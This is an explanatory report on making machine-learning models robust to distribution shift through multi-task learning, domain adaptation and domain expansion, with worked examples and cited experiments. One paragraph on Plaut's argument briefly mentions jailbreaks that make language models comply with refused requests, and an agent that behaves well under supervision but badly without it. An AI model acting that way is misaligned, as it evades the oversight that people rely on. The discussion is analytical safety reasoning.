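# Multi-task learning, domain adaptation and domain expansion for robustness to new environments

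## What goes wrong in a new environment, and three responses

Machine-learning models learn from examples and usually work best on inputs that resemble those examples. A program trained to find pedestrians in photographs from a sunny city may miss them in snow, and a program trained on X-rays from one hospital may do worse on X-rays from another. Any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called *distribution shift*.

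Three families of techniques address this problem. *Multi-task learning* trains one network on several tasks at once, in the hope that what works for all of them will also work in a new environment. *Unsupervised domain adaptation* adjusts a model using unlabelled data from the new environment. *Domain expansion* trains a model on the new environment without the old data, and tries to keep it working in both environments.

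### Training, representation and pretraining

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. To train one, a developer collects pairs (x, y), where x is an input such as a photograph and y is the correct output, or *label*, such as "pedestrian". People usually supply the labels by hand, which makes them expensive. A *loss function* ℓ measures how wrong an output is; the simplest gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, define training as the search for the function h with the lowest average loss on the n examples at hand:

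R̂(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

For a neural network, the search makes many small changes to the weights, most of which lower the loss a little. But the developer wants a low expected loss on future inputs, R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]. For any given h, the average loss over the n examples approaches R(h) as n grows, provided that the examples and the future inputs come from the same distribution, with the same kinds of cases in the same proportions. In a new environment the distribution is different, so a low training loss guarantees little about the loss on future inputs.

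The earlier layers of a neural network turn an input into a list of numbers, called its *representation* or *features*, and the last layer turns the features into a prediction. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) writes this as f = w ∘ φ, where φ computes the features and w classifies them. Many remedies for distribution shift work on φ. If a pedestrian in the dark and one in daylight produce similar features, the same classifier can handle both.

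Few developers now start from random weights. Most take a network already trained on a large, general dataset (*pretraining*) and continue training it on a smaller set chosen for the job (*fine-tuning*). Pretraining may reduce the harm from a shift, since the network has already processed varied inputs. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) changed colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions in simulated robot tasks. The success rate fell by 8 to 10 points on average for a robot model with web-scale pretraining and by about 29 for one without it. The pretrained model also had a far larger vision component, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. On unchanged scenes, the pretrained model succeeded less often than the other.

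### Domains, tasks and three kinds of shift

A *task* is what the model has to predict or do, such as naming objects or estimating depth. A *domain*, or environment, is a distribution of inputs together with the rule that assigns their correct outputs. One task can arise in many domains. The *source domain* is the one with labelled training data, and the *target domain* is the new one in which the model must work. Kouw and Loog describe a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. Its images differ from those of other scanners because of its calibration, make and settings, so a system trained on images from other scanners does badly on them. Labelling new images would take radiologists' time.

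Suppose a developer trains a road camera's model to name the objects in daytime images, and the city then uses the camera at night. Three things could change, and each can be defined in terms of probabilities.

Under **covariate shift**, how often each input occurs changes, but the correct output for each input stays the same. In other words, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. For example, a model trained on day images may be used at night, when images are darker and full of glare, but pedestrians should still be labeled as pedestrians. The model can fail on these images because training reduced its average loss over day images, and mistakes on dark images didn't count toward that average.

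In **label shift**, the classes change in frequency but each class looks the same, so p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. Suppose street lighting makes every vehicle look the same at night as it does by day, but lorries make up more of the traffic at night. Suppose also that a certain blurred outline fits 20% of lorries and 10% of vans. By day there are three vans for every lorry, so an object with that outline is a lorry 40% of the time, and "van" is the better guess. At night there are equal numbers of each, so it is a lorry 67% of the time, and "lorry" is the better guess.

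In **conditional shift**, the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes, so p(y|x) is different. Suppose the people who labelled the day images counted someone pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, while those labelling the night images count the same person as a pedestrian. The same picture would then have a different correct label, and no number of unlabelled night images would reveal the new rule. Many authors call this *concept shift*; *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, treats the two terms as synonyms.

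The three kinds of shift can overlap. In the lorry example, p(y|x) also changed, from 40% to 67%, only because the proportions changed. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) avoids some of the overlap by reserving "concept shift" for cases in which p(x) stays fixed. Real changes of environment usually mix all three. For example, a driving system that moves from Boston to Singapore encounters unfamiliar streets, a different mix of traffic and cars that drive on the other side of the road.

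Xu also ran the day-to-night case on real road images, training each version of a small object detector on 40,000 images and varying only the share taken at night. Performance was measured by mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. The detector trained only on day images scored 31.8% at night. With 5,000 night images the score was 41.9%, and with 20,000 it was 45.5%, so the first 5,000 gave nearly three-quarters of the improvement. The detector is old, so its scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the pattern shows why even a little data from the target domain is worth having.

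### How far a current model falls

More recently, *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) examined models that plan a car's path directly from its sensors. The standard test for these models, NAVSIM, scores each planned path from 0 to 100 for staying on the road, avoiding collisions and making progress. Almost 90% of its test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene, so a model can score well partly by memorising places from its training data.

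Poh and colleagues trained each model twice, once on the usual data and once on data from separate areas of the same four cities. They compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. For many of these scenes, only the usual data included other drives through the same place.

| Model | Score with the usual training data | Score when the places are new | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
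| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | −3.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | −6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | −3.8 |
| Control without sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 | −1.5 |

The control model uses only the car's own motion and cannot recognise a place, so its 1.5-point loss is a rough estimate of how much of the loss comes from other differences between the training sets. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed and 0.7 where none had. Most of the loss came from scenes where the model failed completely. DrivoR, a recent leader on this test, scored zero on 2.7% of scenes with the usual training data and on 5.5% when the places were new.

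Scores fell further in an entirely new city. When Poh and colleagues left Pittsburgh out of training, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser each lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. The result may depend on the type of test, since an earlier study by Löwens and colleagues also left out Pittsburgh and found no drop for DrivoR on a benchmark that partly re-renders its scenes.

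Accuracy does not always fall in a new environment. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took AI agents that were already near the ceiling on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing the computations behind published research, and gave them new tasks, mainly from engineering and physics. The top five agents remained statistically indistinguishable, and the paper concludes that their high accuracy carried over. But there were only 19 tasks, so the uncertainty was large. GPT-5 scored 89.5%, with an uncertainty range of 69% to 97%.

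### Distribution shift and failures in deployment

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that many failures of deployed AI systems are cases of distribution shift. Developers would presumably not release a system that behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly in use, the likely cause is some difference between the two settings. Plaut's examples include a self-driving car that failed to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse.

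Plaut allows several exceptions. A fault may already have existed in training but been too rare to notice, escaped testing, or seemed acceptable. Agents that are each safe alone can cause harm together. Privacy problems seem largely unrelated to distribution shift.

The inference depends on thorough testing before release, since weak testing misses existing faults that then surface later. Plaut also uses a broad notion of shift, which includes an agent that behaves well under supervision and badly without it. Calling this a shift is reasonable, but it does not provide a remedy. Methods that learn from target data cannot learn from jailbreaks that nobody has written yet, because developers have no samples of them. Plaut proposes that systems detect unfamiliar situations and then ask for help or fall back on a cautious action.

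### Three aims that are easy to confuse

"Robust to a new environment" can mean several things. The invented figures below describe the road camera before and after two kinds of adaptation.

| Model (invented figures) | Accuracy by day | Accuracy at night |
|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation: day images only | 92% | 61% |
| Adapted for the night alone | 74% | 83% |
| Adapted for the night, with the day protected | 90% | 80% |

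If the camera will run only at night, only performance in the new domain matters, and the model at 83% is the best choice. Any adaptation method must beat the 61% of the unadapted model, known as the *source-only baseline*, but methods do not always do so. *Negative transfer* occurs when training on additional tasks or domains makes a model worse than it would be without them.

A camera that runs around the clock also has to work in the old domain. If half its images come from each domain, adapting for the night alone raises its average only from 76.5% to 78.5%, because losses by day offset most of the gain at night. The model that protects daytime performance averages 85%. *Retention* means how much of its earlier performance a model keeps after further training, and a paper that reports only night results omits it.

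Handling domains absent from training is another separate aim. Neither column covers thick fog, for example, and a model that gained 22 points at night might gain nothing in fog.

Real gains can be much smaller than these. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) used a driving model trained only in Boston. The model's planned path differed from the recorded one by an average of 0.61 metres in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Adapting the model during use removed 10% to 36% of the added error, depending on the district.

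### What each technique needs

The choice among the techniques often comes down to which data a developer has, and at what point.

| Technique | Data it needs | Data it does without | When it needs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task learning | Labelled data for several tasks | Any data from the new domain | In advance, before the new domain is known |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled source data and unlabelled target data | Target labels | Once the target domain is known and someone has collected inputs from it |
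| Domain expansion | A model trained on the old domain and labelled data from the new one | The old training data | After the original training, when the new domain arrives |

Multi-task learning is the only one of these responses that a developer can use without knowing where the model will be used, but it also gives the least assurance about new domains. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, a multi-task learner is tested on the same domains it was trained on, so any robustness elsewhere is a by-product that needs separate evidence. Multi-task learning also assumes that the tasks are related, as *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013) states.

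Unsupervised adaptation suits the road camera well because night images cost almost nothing to record, while labels are expensive. The strength of any guarantee based on unlabeled images depends on assumptions about the shift, and the bicycle example shows one way they can fail.

Domain expansion suits a developer who has downloaded a trained network but not the data it was trained on. In *Less-forgetful Learning for Domain Expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, Jung, Ju and colleagues (2017) also require the finished network to work in both domains without being told which one an input comes from. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new.

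Two neighbouring fields have similar names. *Domain generalization* trains a model on labelled data from several domains, then tests it on another domain that contributed no training data, labelled or unlabelled. *Continual learning* deals with domains or tasks that arrive one after another, and Jung and colleagues treat domain expansion as the case with just two domains, an old one and a new one.

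## How training on several tasks shapes a shared network

Multi-task learning can make a network more robust only through the extra tasks' effect on its features. Usually, all the tasks share the same early layers, and each task has its own small output part, called a *head*. The road camera's network could have one head that names objects and another that estimates their distance.

### The objective and one training step

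Let φ be the shared part of the network, hₜ the head for task t, and Lₜ the average loss on that task's training examples. Training searches for the φ and the heads that make this weighted sum as small as possible:

L = Σₜ λₜ Lₜ(hₜ ∘ φ)

The developer chooses the task weights λₜ, which matter partly because losses come in different units. A squared distance error is 10,000 times larger in centimetres than in metres, so a change of units alone could let the distance task dominate training.

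A training step starts with a small batch of images. The shared layers compute features for each image, the two heads turn the features into object names and distances, and the program compares these outputs with the labels to get the two losses. It then calculates the *gradient* of each loss, a list of numbers that gives, for every weight in the network, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss. The distance labels do not affect the object head, since that head plays no part in estimating distance. But both losses depend on the shared layers, so the program updates those layers using the combined gradient λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂, which is the only way the tasks influence each other.

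This design is called *hard parameter sharing*. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) describe it in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* as still the main approach in vision, language and speech. In *soft parameter sharing*, each task has its own network, and training ties the networks together loosely, for example by penalizing differences between their weights with a term such as μ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖². A large μ makes the networks nearly identical, while μ = 0 leaves them independent. Soft sharing gives unrelated tasks more room to differ but saves little memory, since three tasks need about three networks.

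Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, found that a large shared layer plus a small private layer for the main task sometimes works better than sharing everything.

### Why related tasks can help each other

Caruana trained small networks on three problems, with and without extra tasks. In a simulated driving problem, the network had to choose a steering direction from a single row of 32 pixels. Adding eight tasks, including finding the road's edges and centre line, cut the steering error by 16% compared with the best single-task network trained on the same images. With pictures from a robot's camera, extra tasks cut the error in locating doorknobs by 24%.

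In the third problem, the main task was to identify the pneumonia patients at lowest risk of dying, and the extra tasks were to predict lab results that doctors would have only after admitting a patient. The error rate fell by 6% to 12%, though not all of these differences were statistically significant. All three experiments measured accuracy on the same kind of data as in training, so they did not test robustness in a new domain.

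Extra outputs could help a network for reasons unrelated to the content of the extra tasks, for instance by adding noise that reduces overfitting. To test this, Caruana randomly shuffled the extra labels among the training examples. The networks then performed about as well as single-task ones, so the benefit depended on the information in the extra labels.

Caruana's explanations all depend on the tasks' gradients being added together in the shared layers. Suppose naming objects and estimating distance both require finding an object's outline. If the errors in the two sets of labels are independent, they partly cancel, so the network learns the outline as if it had more data. Caruana calls this *data amplification*. The clearer signal also makes it easier to separate relevant pixels from irrelevant ones, which is *attribute selection*.

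*Eavesdropping* occurs when a feature is easy to learn from one task and hard to learn from another. For example, distance changes abruptly at the edge of an object, so distance labels may show the outline more directly than object names do. Once the shared network has learned the outline from distance labels, the object head can use it too.

*Representation bias* concerns which of several possible solutions training reaches. Caruana built a case where one task had two equally good solutions, A and B, and another task had A and C. Networks trained on both tasks usually reached A. But when the first task always led to B, the second usually ended at C, although A was equally good for it.

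The steering problem also suggests how an extra task might make a network more robust. Lane markings take up little of the image, vary in appearance and are sometimes missing, so networks trained only on steering often don't use them. A network also trained to locate the markings develops features for them, which the steering head can use.

### A worked example with a misleading background

Suppose the road camera has to tell pedestrians from vehicles, and in every training image the pedestrians are on the pavement and the vehicles are on the road. Let s be +1 for an upright outline and −1 for a wide one, and let c be +1 for pavement and −1 for road. The correct output is +1 for a pedestrian and −1 for a vehicle, so in training it always equals both s and c. Suppose the shared part of the network computes a single feature:

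z = p·s + q·c, with p + q = 1

Any such mixture of outline and ground gives the right answer on every training image, so the training loss favours neither, but the training procedure favours the ground. The ground covers more of the image, so suppose its signal reaches the network three times as strongly. If the weights start near zero, the ground's weight grows three times as fast as the outline's and multiplies a signal three times as strong. The ground therefore contributes nine times as much as the outline, and z = 0.1s + 0.9c. When a pedestrian steps onto the road, z = 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the camera reports a vehicle.

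Suppose the network also learns a second task, deciding whether an outline is upright. The images for this task come from crossings, car parks and pavements with parked vans, where each outline appears equally often on each kind of ground. The second head multiplies z by a number v, and its average squared error is (1 − vp)² + (vq)². The best choice of v reduces this error to q²/(p² + q²).

| Contributions to the shared feature | Loss on pedestrian task | Loss on outline task, varied ground | Loss on outline task, ordinary streets | Value of z for a pedestrian on the road |
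|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 outline, 0.9 ground | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.8 (wrong) |
| 0.5 outline, 0.5 ground | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 (undecided) |
| 1 outline, 0 ground | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (right) |

When the ground varies, relying on the background raises the loss, and only the pure outline feature brings the total loss to zero. The network now recognises the pedestrian on the road, although the pedestrian task's training data never included a pedestrian on a road.

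If the outline task instead uses images from ordinary streets, upright outlines again appear only on pavement. The same shortcut then works for both tasks, every mixture has zero loss, and training returns to 0.1 and 0.9, so the second task brings no benefit. A second task could even do harm if it were to detect pavement in the varied images, because training would then drive the outline's contribution to zero.

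The example assumes a single shared feature. A real network has thousands, so it can represent both the outline and the ground, and the pedestrian head may keep using the ground. The benefit also came from images that broke the link between outline and ground. Pedestrian labels for those images would have fixed the problem more directly, so the extra task is mainly useful when its labels are easier to get than pedestrian labels.

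### What the theory guarantees

A more general argument applies when many tasks could use the same features. Suppose a task needs *a* examples if the network already has the right features, and learning those features takes another *b*. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, showed that with *T* tasks, each needs roughly *a* + *b*/*T* examples, because the examples needed to learn the features are divided among the tasks. If *a* is 100 and *b* is 10,000, a task on its own needs about 10,100 examples, while each of 100 tasks needs about 200.

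Baxter also showed that features that work on enough training tasks will probably work on new tasks. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, gave a sharper version of this result. Suppose a developer trains on T tasks with n examples each, keeps the shared features φ, and then trains a new head on n examples of a new task. The *excess loss* is the gap between the expected loss on such new tasks and the lowest that any permitted features and heads could reach. For many kinds of features, the bound has this form, with probability at least 1 − δ:

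excess loss ≤ A/√T + B/√n + √(8 ln(4/δ)/T)

A measures the variety of features the network could compute, so A/√T is the error from choosing among them. B/√n is the error from training the new head. On the original tasks, the error from choosing features shrinks with the total number of examples, as 1/√(nT). On new tasks, it shrinks only with the number of original tasks, so more examples of those tasks cannot make up for having few tasks.

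The guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of tasks. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.94 with 40 tasks, and reducing it to 0.06 takes about 10,000 tasks. Caruana had criticised earlier bounds of this kind as too loose to ensure that extra tasks help.

Both results also assume that the new task comes from the same distribution of tasks as the old ones. Baxter calls this distribution an "environment", although elsewhere the word usually means a single setting, such as a city at night. In one of Baxter's examples, a similarity measure learned from 400 Japanese characters helped with 2,600 others. The new characters came from the same script, so the assumption was plausible.

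It is less plausible for the road camera. In Maurer and colleagues' theory, a task includes its inputs as well as its labels, so naming objects by day and naming them at night are different tasks. A new night-time task may be another draw from the same mixture if the training tasks cover a mixture of hours, weather and cities. But if all the training tasks use daytime images, the guarantee does not extend to the night, however many tasks there are.

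The bounds apply to the best solution of the training problem, which training may not find. According to the PRECISE Center's *Breaking New Ground in Multi-Task Transfer Learning* (2025), standard training algorithms can fail to find good solutions even in the simplest settings, and unrealistic assumptions in earlier theory had hidden this.

### Negative transfer and the choice of tasks

Extra tasks sometimes make a network worse. In one of Caruana's experiments, a robot predicted what its sensors would detect 1, 2, 4 and 8 metres ahead. Training on all four distances together cut the error by 11% at 8 metres but raised it by 3% at 1 metre, although the rise was not statistically significant. Caruana suspected that hard tasks often gain more than easy ones because they have more room to improve. In the pneumonia problem, adding an output with a different loss function cut the error by 11%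 when the network picked the safest tenth of patients, but raised it by 2% when it picked the safest half.

*Task grouping* means deciding which tasks should share a network. Crawshaw (2020), in *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, calls this a non-trivial problem in itself. Trying every combination soon takes too much computation, since even ten tasks form 1,023 possible groups. There is also no accepted definition of related tasks that would show in advance which ones to group, and Caruana advised testing multi-task learning on each new problem.

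A network with enough capacity can do some of the grouping itself. Caruana trained one network on 120 artificial functions and found that the more closely two functions were related, the more internal units they shared. Performance often dropped when the shared layer was much smaller than the single-task layers combined.

Comparing the gradients of two tasks takes less computation and gives some indication of whether training on one helps the other. A small gradient step of size η on task 1 changes the loss on task 2 by about −η(g₁·g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two tasks' losses. The step helps both tasks if the dot product g₁·g₂ is positive and hurts task 2 if it is negative. Because this describes a single moment in training, it is only a rough guide to the final result.

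### Conflicting gradients and PCGrad

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) say that two gradients *conflict* when their dot product is negative. They argue that conflict does damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and the curvature makes the dominant task improve less, and the other task worsen more, than their gradients predict. They do not regard conflict alone as harmful, because the sum of the gradients still points in the right direction for the total loss.

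Their remedy, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient. Consider a network with only two shared weights, where g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). The dot product is −1, so the gradients conflict. PCGrad projects each gradient onto the directions at right angles to the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂/‖g₂‖²) g₂ = (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (½, ½)

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₂·g₁/‖g₁‖²) g₁ = (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1)

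The new gradients add up to (½, 1½), and the network takes a small step in the opposite direction. The table compares this step with those from the plain sum and from MGDA, an older method that looks for a direction to improve every task. The loss reductions are per unit of step size.

| Method | Combined gradient | Reduction in task 1's loss | Reduction in task 2's loss | Task weights that give the same step |
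|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 and 1.5 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

PCGrad improves both tasks, while the plain sum leaves task 1 unchanged. Part of this difference comes from PCGrad's longer step. Per unit of distance moved, the plain sum reduces the total loss slightly more (1 versus 0.95) because it follows the steepest path. In this example, PCGrad takes the same step as an ordinary weighted sum with weights of 2 and 1.5 (last column).

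PCGrad also stops the shared layers from learning when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because both projections are then zero. This happens even when one gradient is larger and the total loss could still fall. With more than two tasks, removing one conflict can create another, and *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) points out that such projection methods then can't guarantee an update that avoids conflict with every task. PCGrad handles the tasks in random order, and *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) suggests that because this order matters, removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be correct.

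PCGrad nonetheless performed well in the original experiments. On an image-classification problem split into 20 tasks, Yu and colleagues reached 71% accuracy by training one network with PCGrad, compared with 67.7% for separate networks. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, a network trained with PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in the smaller test and about 70% of the 50 in the larger one. A single network with ordinary training learned fewer than half of the tasks in each test.

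### Do such methods beat a weighted sum?

Two studies from 2022 concluded that these gains mostly reflect weak baselines. Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad, MGDA and several similar methods with the plain sum, which gives every task a weight of 1. They also gave the plain sum standard protections against overfitting. No special method consistently beat it. On Meta-World, they changed how the training procedure scaled rewards and let it store more past experience, and the plain sum then performed about as well as PCGrad. Training on the 50 tasks took roughly 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 attributes to predict, PCGrad was about 35 times slower than the plain sum because it computes a separate gradient for each task.

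Kurin and colleagues also proved that PCGrad always amounts to changing the task weights at each step, as in the small example, and that these weights are partly random when there are more than two tasks. They suggest that the special methods work partly by preventing overfitting, which other techniques can do with less computation.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tuned the task weights instead of fixing them at 1. If every loss function were convex, or bowl-shaped, no method could beat a weighted sum of the losses with the right weights. Neural network losses are not convex, so experiments are needed to find out whether another method can do better.

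Xin and colleagues trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, varying the share of French from 10% to 90%. The results formed a trade-off curve between the two languages, and the results of every special method fell on that curve. In most runs, the weights that these methods set automatically barely changed during training. For French and Romanian, where Romanian had far less data, a weighted sum gave the best test results on both languages at once, and no special method matched it.

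Calculating separate gradients also cut the training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues found it better to use the computing power for a model four times as deep. Trained with a weighted sum, this model ran at a similar speed and improved both translations.

Earlier studies may have reached different conclusions because they tuned their baselines too little. In the translation experiments, choosing a coarse set of learning rates (training step sizes) changed the results six to seven times as much as random variation between runs. Published error rates on CelebA ranged from 8.7% to 10.0% for the weighted sum and from 8.3% to 10.8% for MGDA. Yu and colleagues found that PCGrad beat MGDA on that dataset by only 0.26 points.

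The two critical studies disagree about how to weight the tasks' losses. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the loss for labelling each pixel is about ten times the loss for estimating depth. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights good enough, whereas Xin and colleagues got most of their best trade-offs with a weight below 0.2 on the pixel-labelling task. This may be partly because Kurin and colleagues could pick a different stage of training for each performance measure, so no single version of the network had to do well on all of them.

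Tuning the weights also takes a lot of computation. Each of Xin and colleagues' translation curves required 54 trained models for two tasks, and a similar search over ten tasks would be impractical. Several replies address this problem. *AutoScale* (2025) keeps the weighted sum but uses measures such as the angle between gradients to guide the choice of weights. *LDC-MTL* (2025) argues that fixed weights can let one task dominate, but it also criticizes the computation that separate gradients require and seeks to balance the losses with less.

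Other recent work still favours going beyond a weighted sum. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) argues that adjusting the weights of the losses does not directly resolve conflicts between gradients. Kurin and colleagues' proof weakens this argument, since PCGrad also corrects gradients by changing the weights, though its weights can vary from step to step. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) reports that its method, MOSEL, matches or beats gradient-based methods without extra computation. Its tests include CelebA and pairs of overlapping digits, two cases where Kurin and colleagues had found no clear winner.

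*Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026), which applies these tools to models with one task but several loss terms, cautions that special ways of combining gradients are not preferable just because there are several terms. On the present evidence, a developer with a few tasks should tune the learning rate and task weights, and perhaps try a larger model, before computing separate gradients. The case for special methods is stronger when there are too many tasks to tune, but they should still be compared with a well-tuned baseline.

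### Giving each objective its own direction

Another approach changes the features instead of the gradients. *Domain Expansion* (Huang, Vo and colleagues, 2026) assigns each objective its own axis in feature space, at right angles to all the others. The title uses "domain expansion" in a sense unrelated to the one in this report, since the method involves no new environment.

At the start of each pass through the training data, the method computes the features f of a large sample of images and their mean μ. It then finds the directions in which the features vary most, which are the leading eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. With five objectives, it takes the top five directions and gives one to each. The loss for objective m uses only the part of the features that lies along its own axis vₘ:

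fₘ = vₘvₘᵀ(f − μ)

The gradients of different objectives with respect to the features are then at right angles, so they cannot conflict. But the same weights in the earlier layers affect several axes, so the gradients can still conflict when training adjusts those weights.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on about 30,000 computer-generated images of objects. The five objectives were to predict three viewing angles, the object's category and its exact model. When all five used the same type of loss, category accuracy was 99% with the new method, 28% with a weighted sum and 92% with the best of three gradient-based methods. When the two classification objectives used a different loss, the weighted sum scored 99% on both, while the new method scored 98% and 94%. But the new method predicted the angles better, reducing the average error for the horizontal angle from 0.77 to 0.07. The weighted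 sum used one fixed set of weights, so it was not the tuned baseline that Xin and colleagues recommend.

Huang and colleagues tested whether separate axes are wasteful for related tasks, which could otherwise use the same feature, by adding a copy of every objective with its own axis. Most scores on the original five objectives barely changed, but a score for how well the features grouped images of the same model fell from 0.91 to 0.83. The comparisons did not include single-task networks, so they measure how well the method limits interference but not whether the tasks help one another.

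## Evidence that multi-task training helps in new environments

Most of the experiments above tested networks on data like their training data, so they reveal little about robustness. A more direct test is to train one network on a single task and another on several tasks, using the same images from one domain, and compare them in a different domain. The task should stay the same, because a model that can do a new task in a familiar domain may still fail at a familiar task when the domain changes.

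### Driving in simulated bad weather

Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *SHIFT*, using scenes from a driving simulator. They used four tasks: labelling every pixel with a class such as "road", outlining each vehicle, estimating depth, and estimating *optical flow*, which is how far each point moves between two video frames. They trained a network on each of the 15 possible combinations of tasks and tested it in six other conditions, including fog, rain and night. Every network was trained on 5,000 frames from clear daytime, so extra tasks added labels but no images.

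The combination of pixel labelling, depth and outlining improved all three tasks. The table compares it with networks trained on one task each.

| Task | One task, clear day | Three tasks, clear day | One task, other conditions | Three tasks, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel labelling (higher is better) | 69.1 | 75.0 | 24.9 | 42.7 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 17.8 | 16.0 | 49.6 | 34.7 |
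| Vehicle outlining (higher is better) | 63.9 | 65.0 | 34.2 | 36.4 |

Sun and colleagues report improvements of 71.6%, 42.8% and 6.3% in the new conditions. The 42.8% is for depth and comes from dividing the old error by the new one; the error itself fell by 30%. The extra tasks helped pixel labelling more in the new conditions, where accuracy rose by 18 points, than in clear daytime, where it rose by 6.

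The choice of tasks mattered more than their number. Pixel labelling scored 45.1 in the new conditions when trained with outlining alone, but 40.4 when trained with all three other tasks. Optical flow got worse in every combination, and its average error in the new conditions rose from 8.6 pixels to between 9.1 and 10.6. This may be because it compares two frames while the other tasks use one. Yet adding optical flow raised the pixel-labelling score from 24.9 to 31.3, so a task can improve another even when its own results get worse.

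The flow results also show why a small gap in error between old and new conditions is a poor goal in itself. Training flow together with outlining shrank the gap from 2.6 to 0.8 pixels, but only because the error in clear daytime rose from 6.0 to 9.8 pixels.

Training on extra tasks only partly offset the drop in performance under new conditions. With three tasks, the pixel labelling score still fell from 75.0 in clear daytime to 42.7 in other conditions, and to 20.5 at night. Sun and colleagues conclude that the shift in conditions remains a serious threat.

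More or better images may help more than extra tasks do. Sun and colleagues separately trained a network only on pixel labelling, using 20,000 clear-daytime frames at full resolution, and it averaged 63 in the same six conditions. The scores are not directly comparable because the multi-task experiment used smaller images to save memory, but the difference suggests that the extra labels partly made up for missing visual detail. The multi-task results also come from a simulator, and each combination has only one score, with no estimate of how much scores vary between training runs.

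### An extra task that needs no labels

Labels for depth and outlines are expensive outside a simulator. A *self-supervised* task avoids this cost because a program can produce the correct answers from the images. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) rotated each training image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and added a head to identify the rotation. The total loss was the usual classification loss plus half the rotation loss.

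They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on copies of its test images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and frost. The rotation task raised average accuracy on the corrupted images from 72.3% to 76.9%, and accuracy on clean images from 94.7% to 95.5%. Testing only on clean images would have missed most of the benefit. Accuracy rose by 11.6 points for one type of noise and fell slightly only for JPEG compression.

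Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the rotation task makes a network attend to shape. A zebra's stripes look much the same either way up, so a network cannot use texture alone to detect whether the animal is upside down. If shape survives noise and blur better than texture, shape features should help with corrupted images.

Both networks trained on the same original photographs, but the rotation task also passed rotated copies through the shared layers, which takes more computation. The corruptions are artificial and leave the objects and scenes unchanged, so the test covers a narrow kind of covariate shift. Because the rotation task needs no human labels, a developer could also use it to train on images from the new domain, which would be a form of domain adaptation.

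### Resistance to deliberate attacks

*Adversarial inputs* are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. Resistance to them differs from robustness to a new environment, because an attacker searches for the most harmful change, whereas natural changes such as fog aren't chosen to make the model fail. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, models trained in the ordinary way had 72% accuracy on corrupted images and 0% on adversarial ones.

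The usual defence is *adversarial training*, which trains the network on attacked images. Adding the rotation task raised accuracy under attack from 44.8% to 50.4% but slightly lowered accuracy on clean images. When Hendrycks and colleagues added the task to a stronger version of adversarial training, the gain was only 1.2 points.

*Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) makes the more general claim that networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks partly because they train on too few tasks. The argument uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. The larger this gradient, the more an attacker can raise the loss with a change of a given size.

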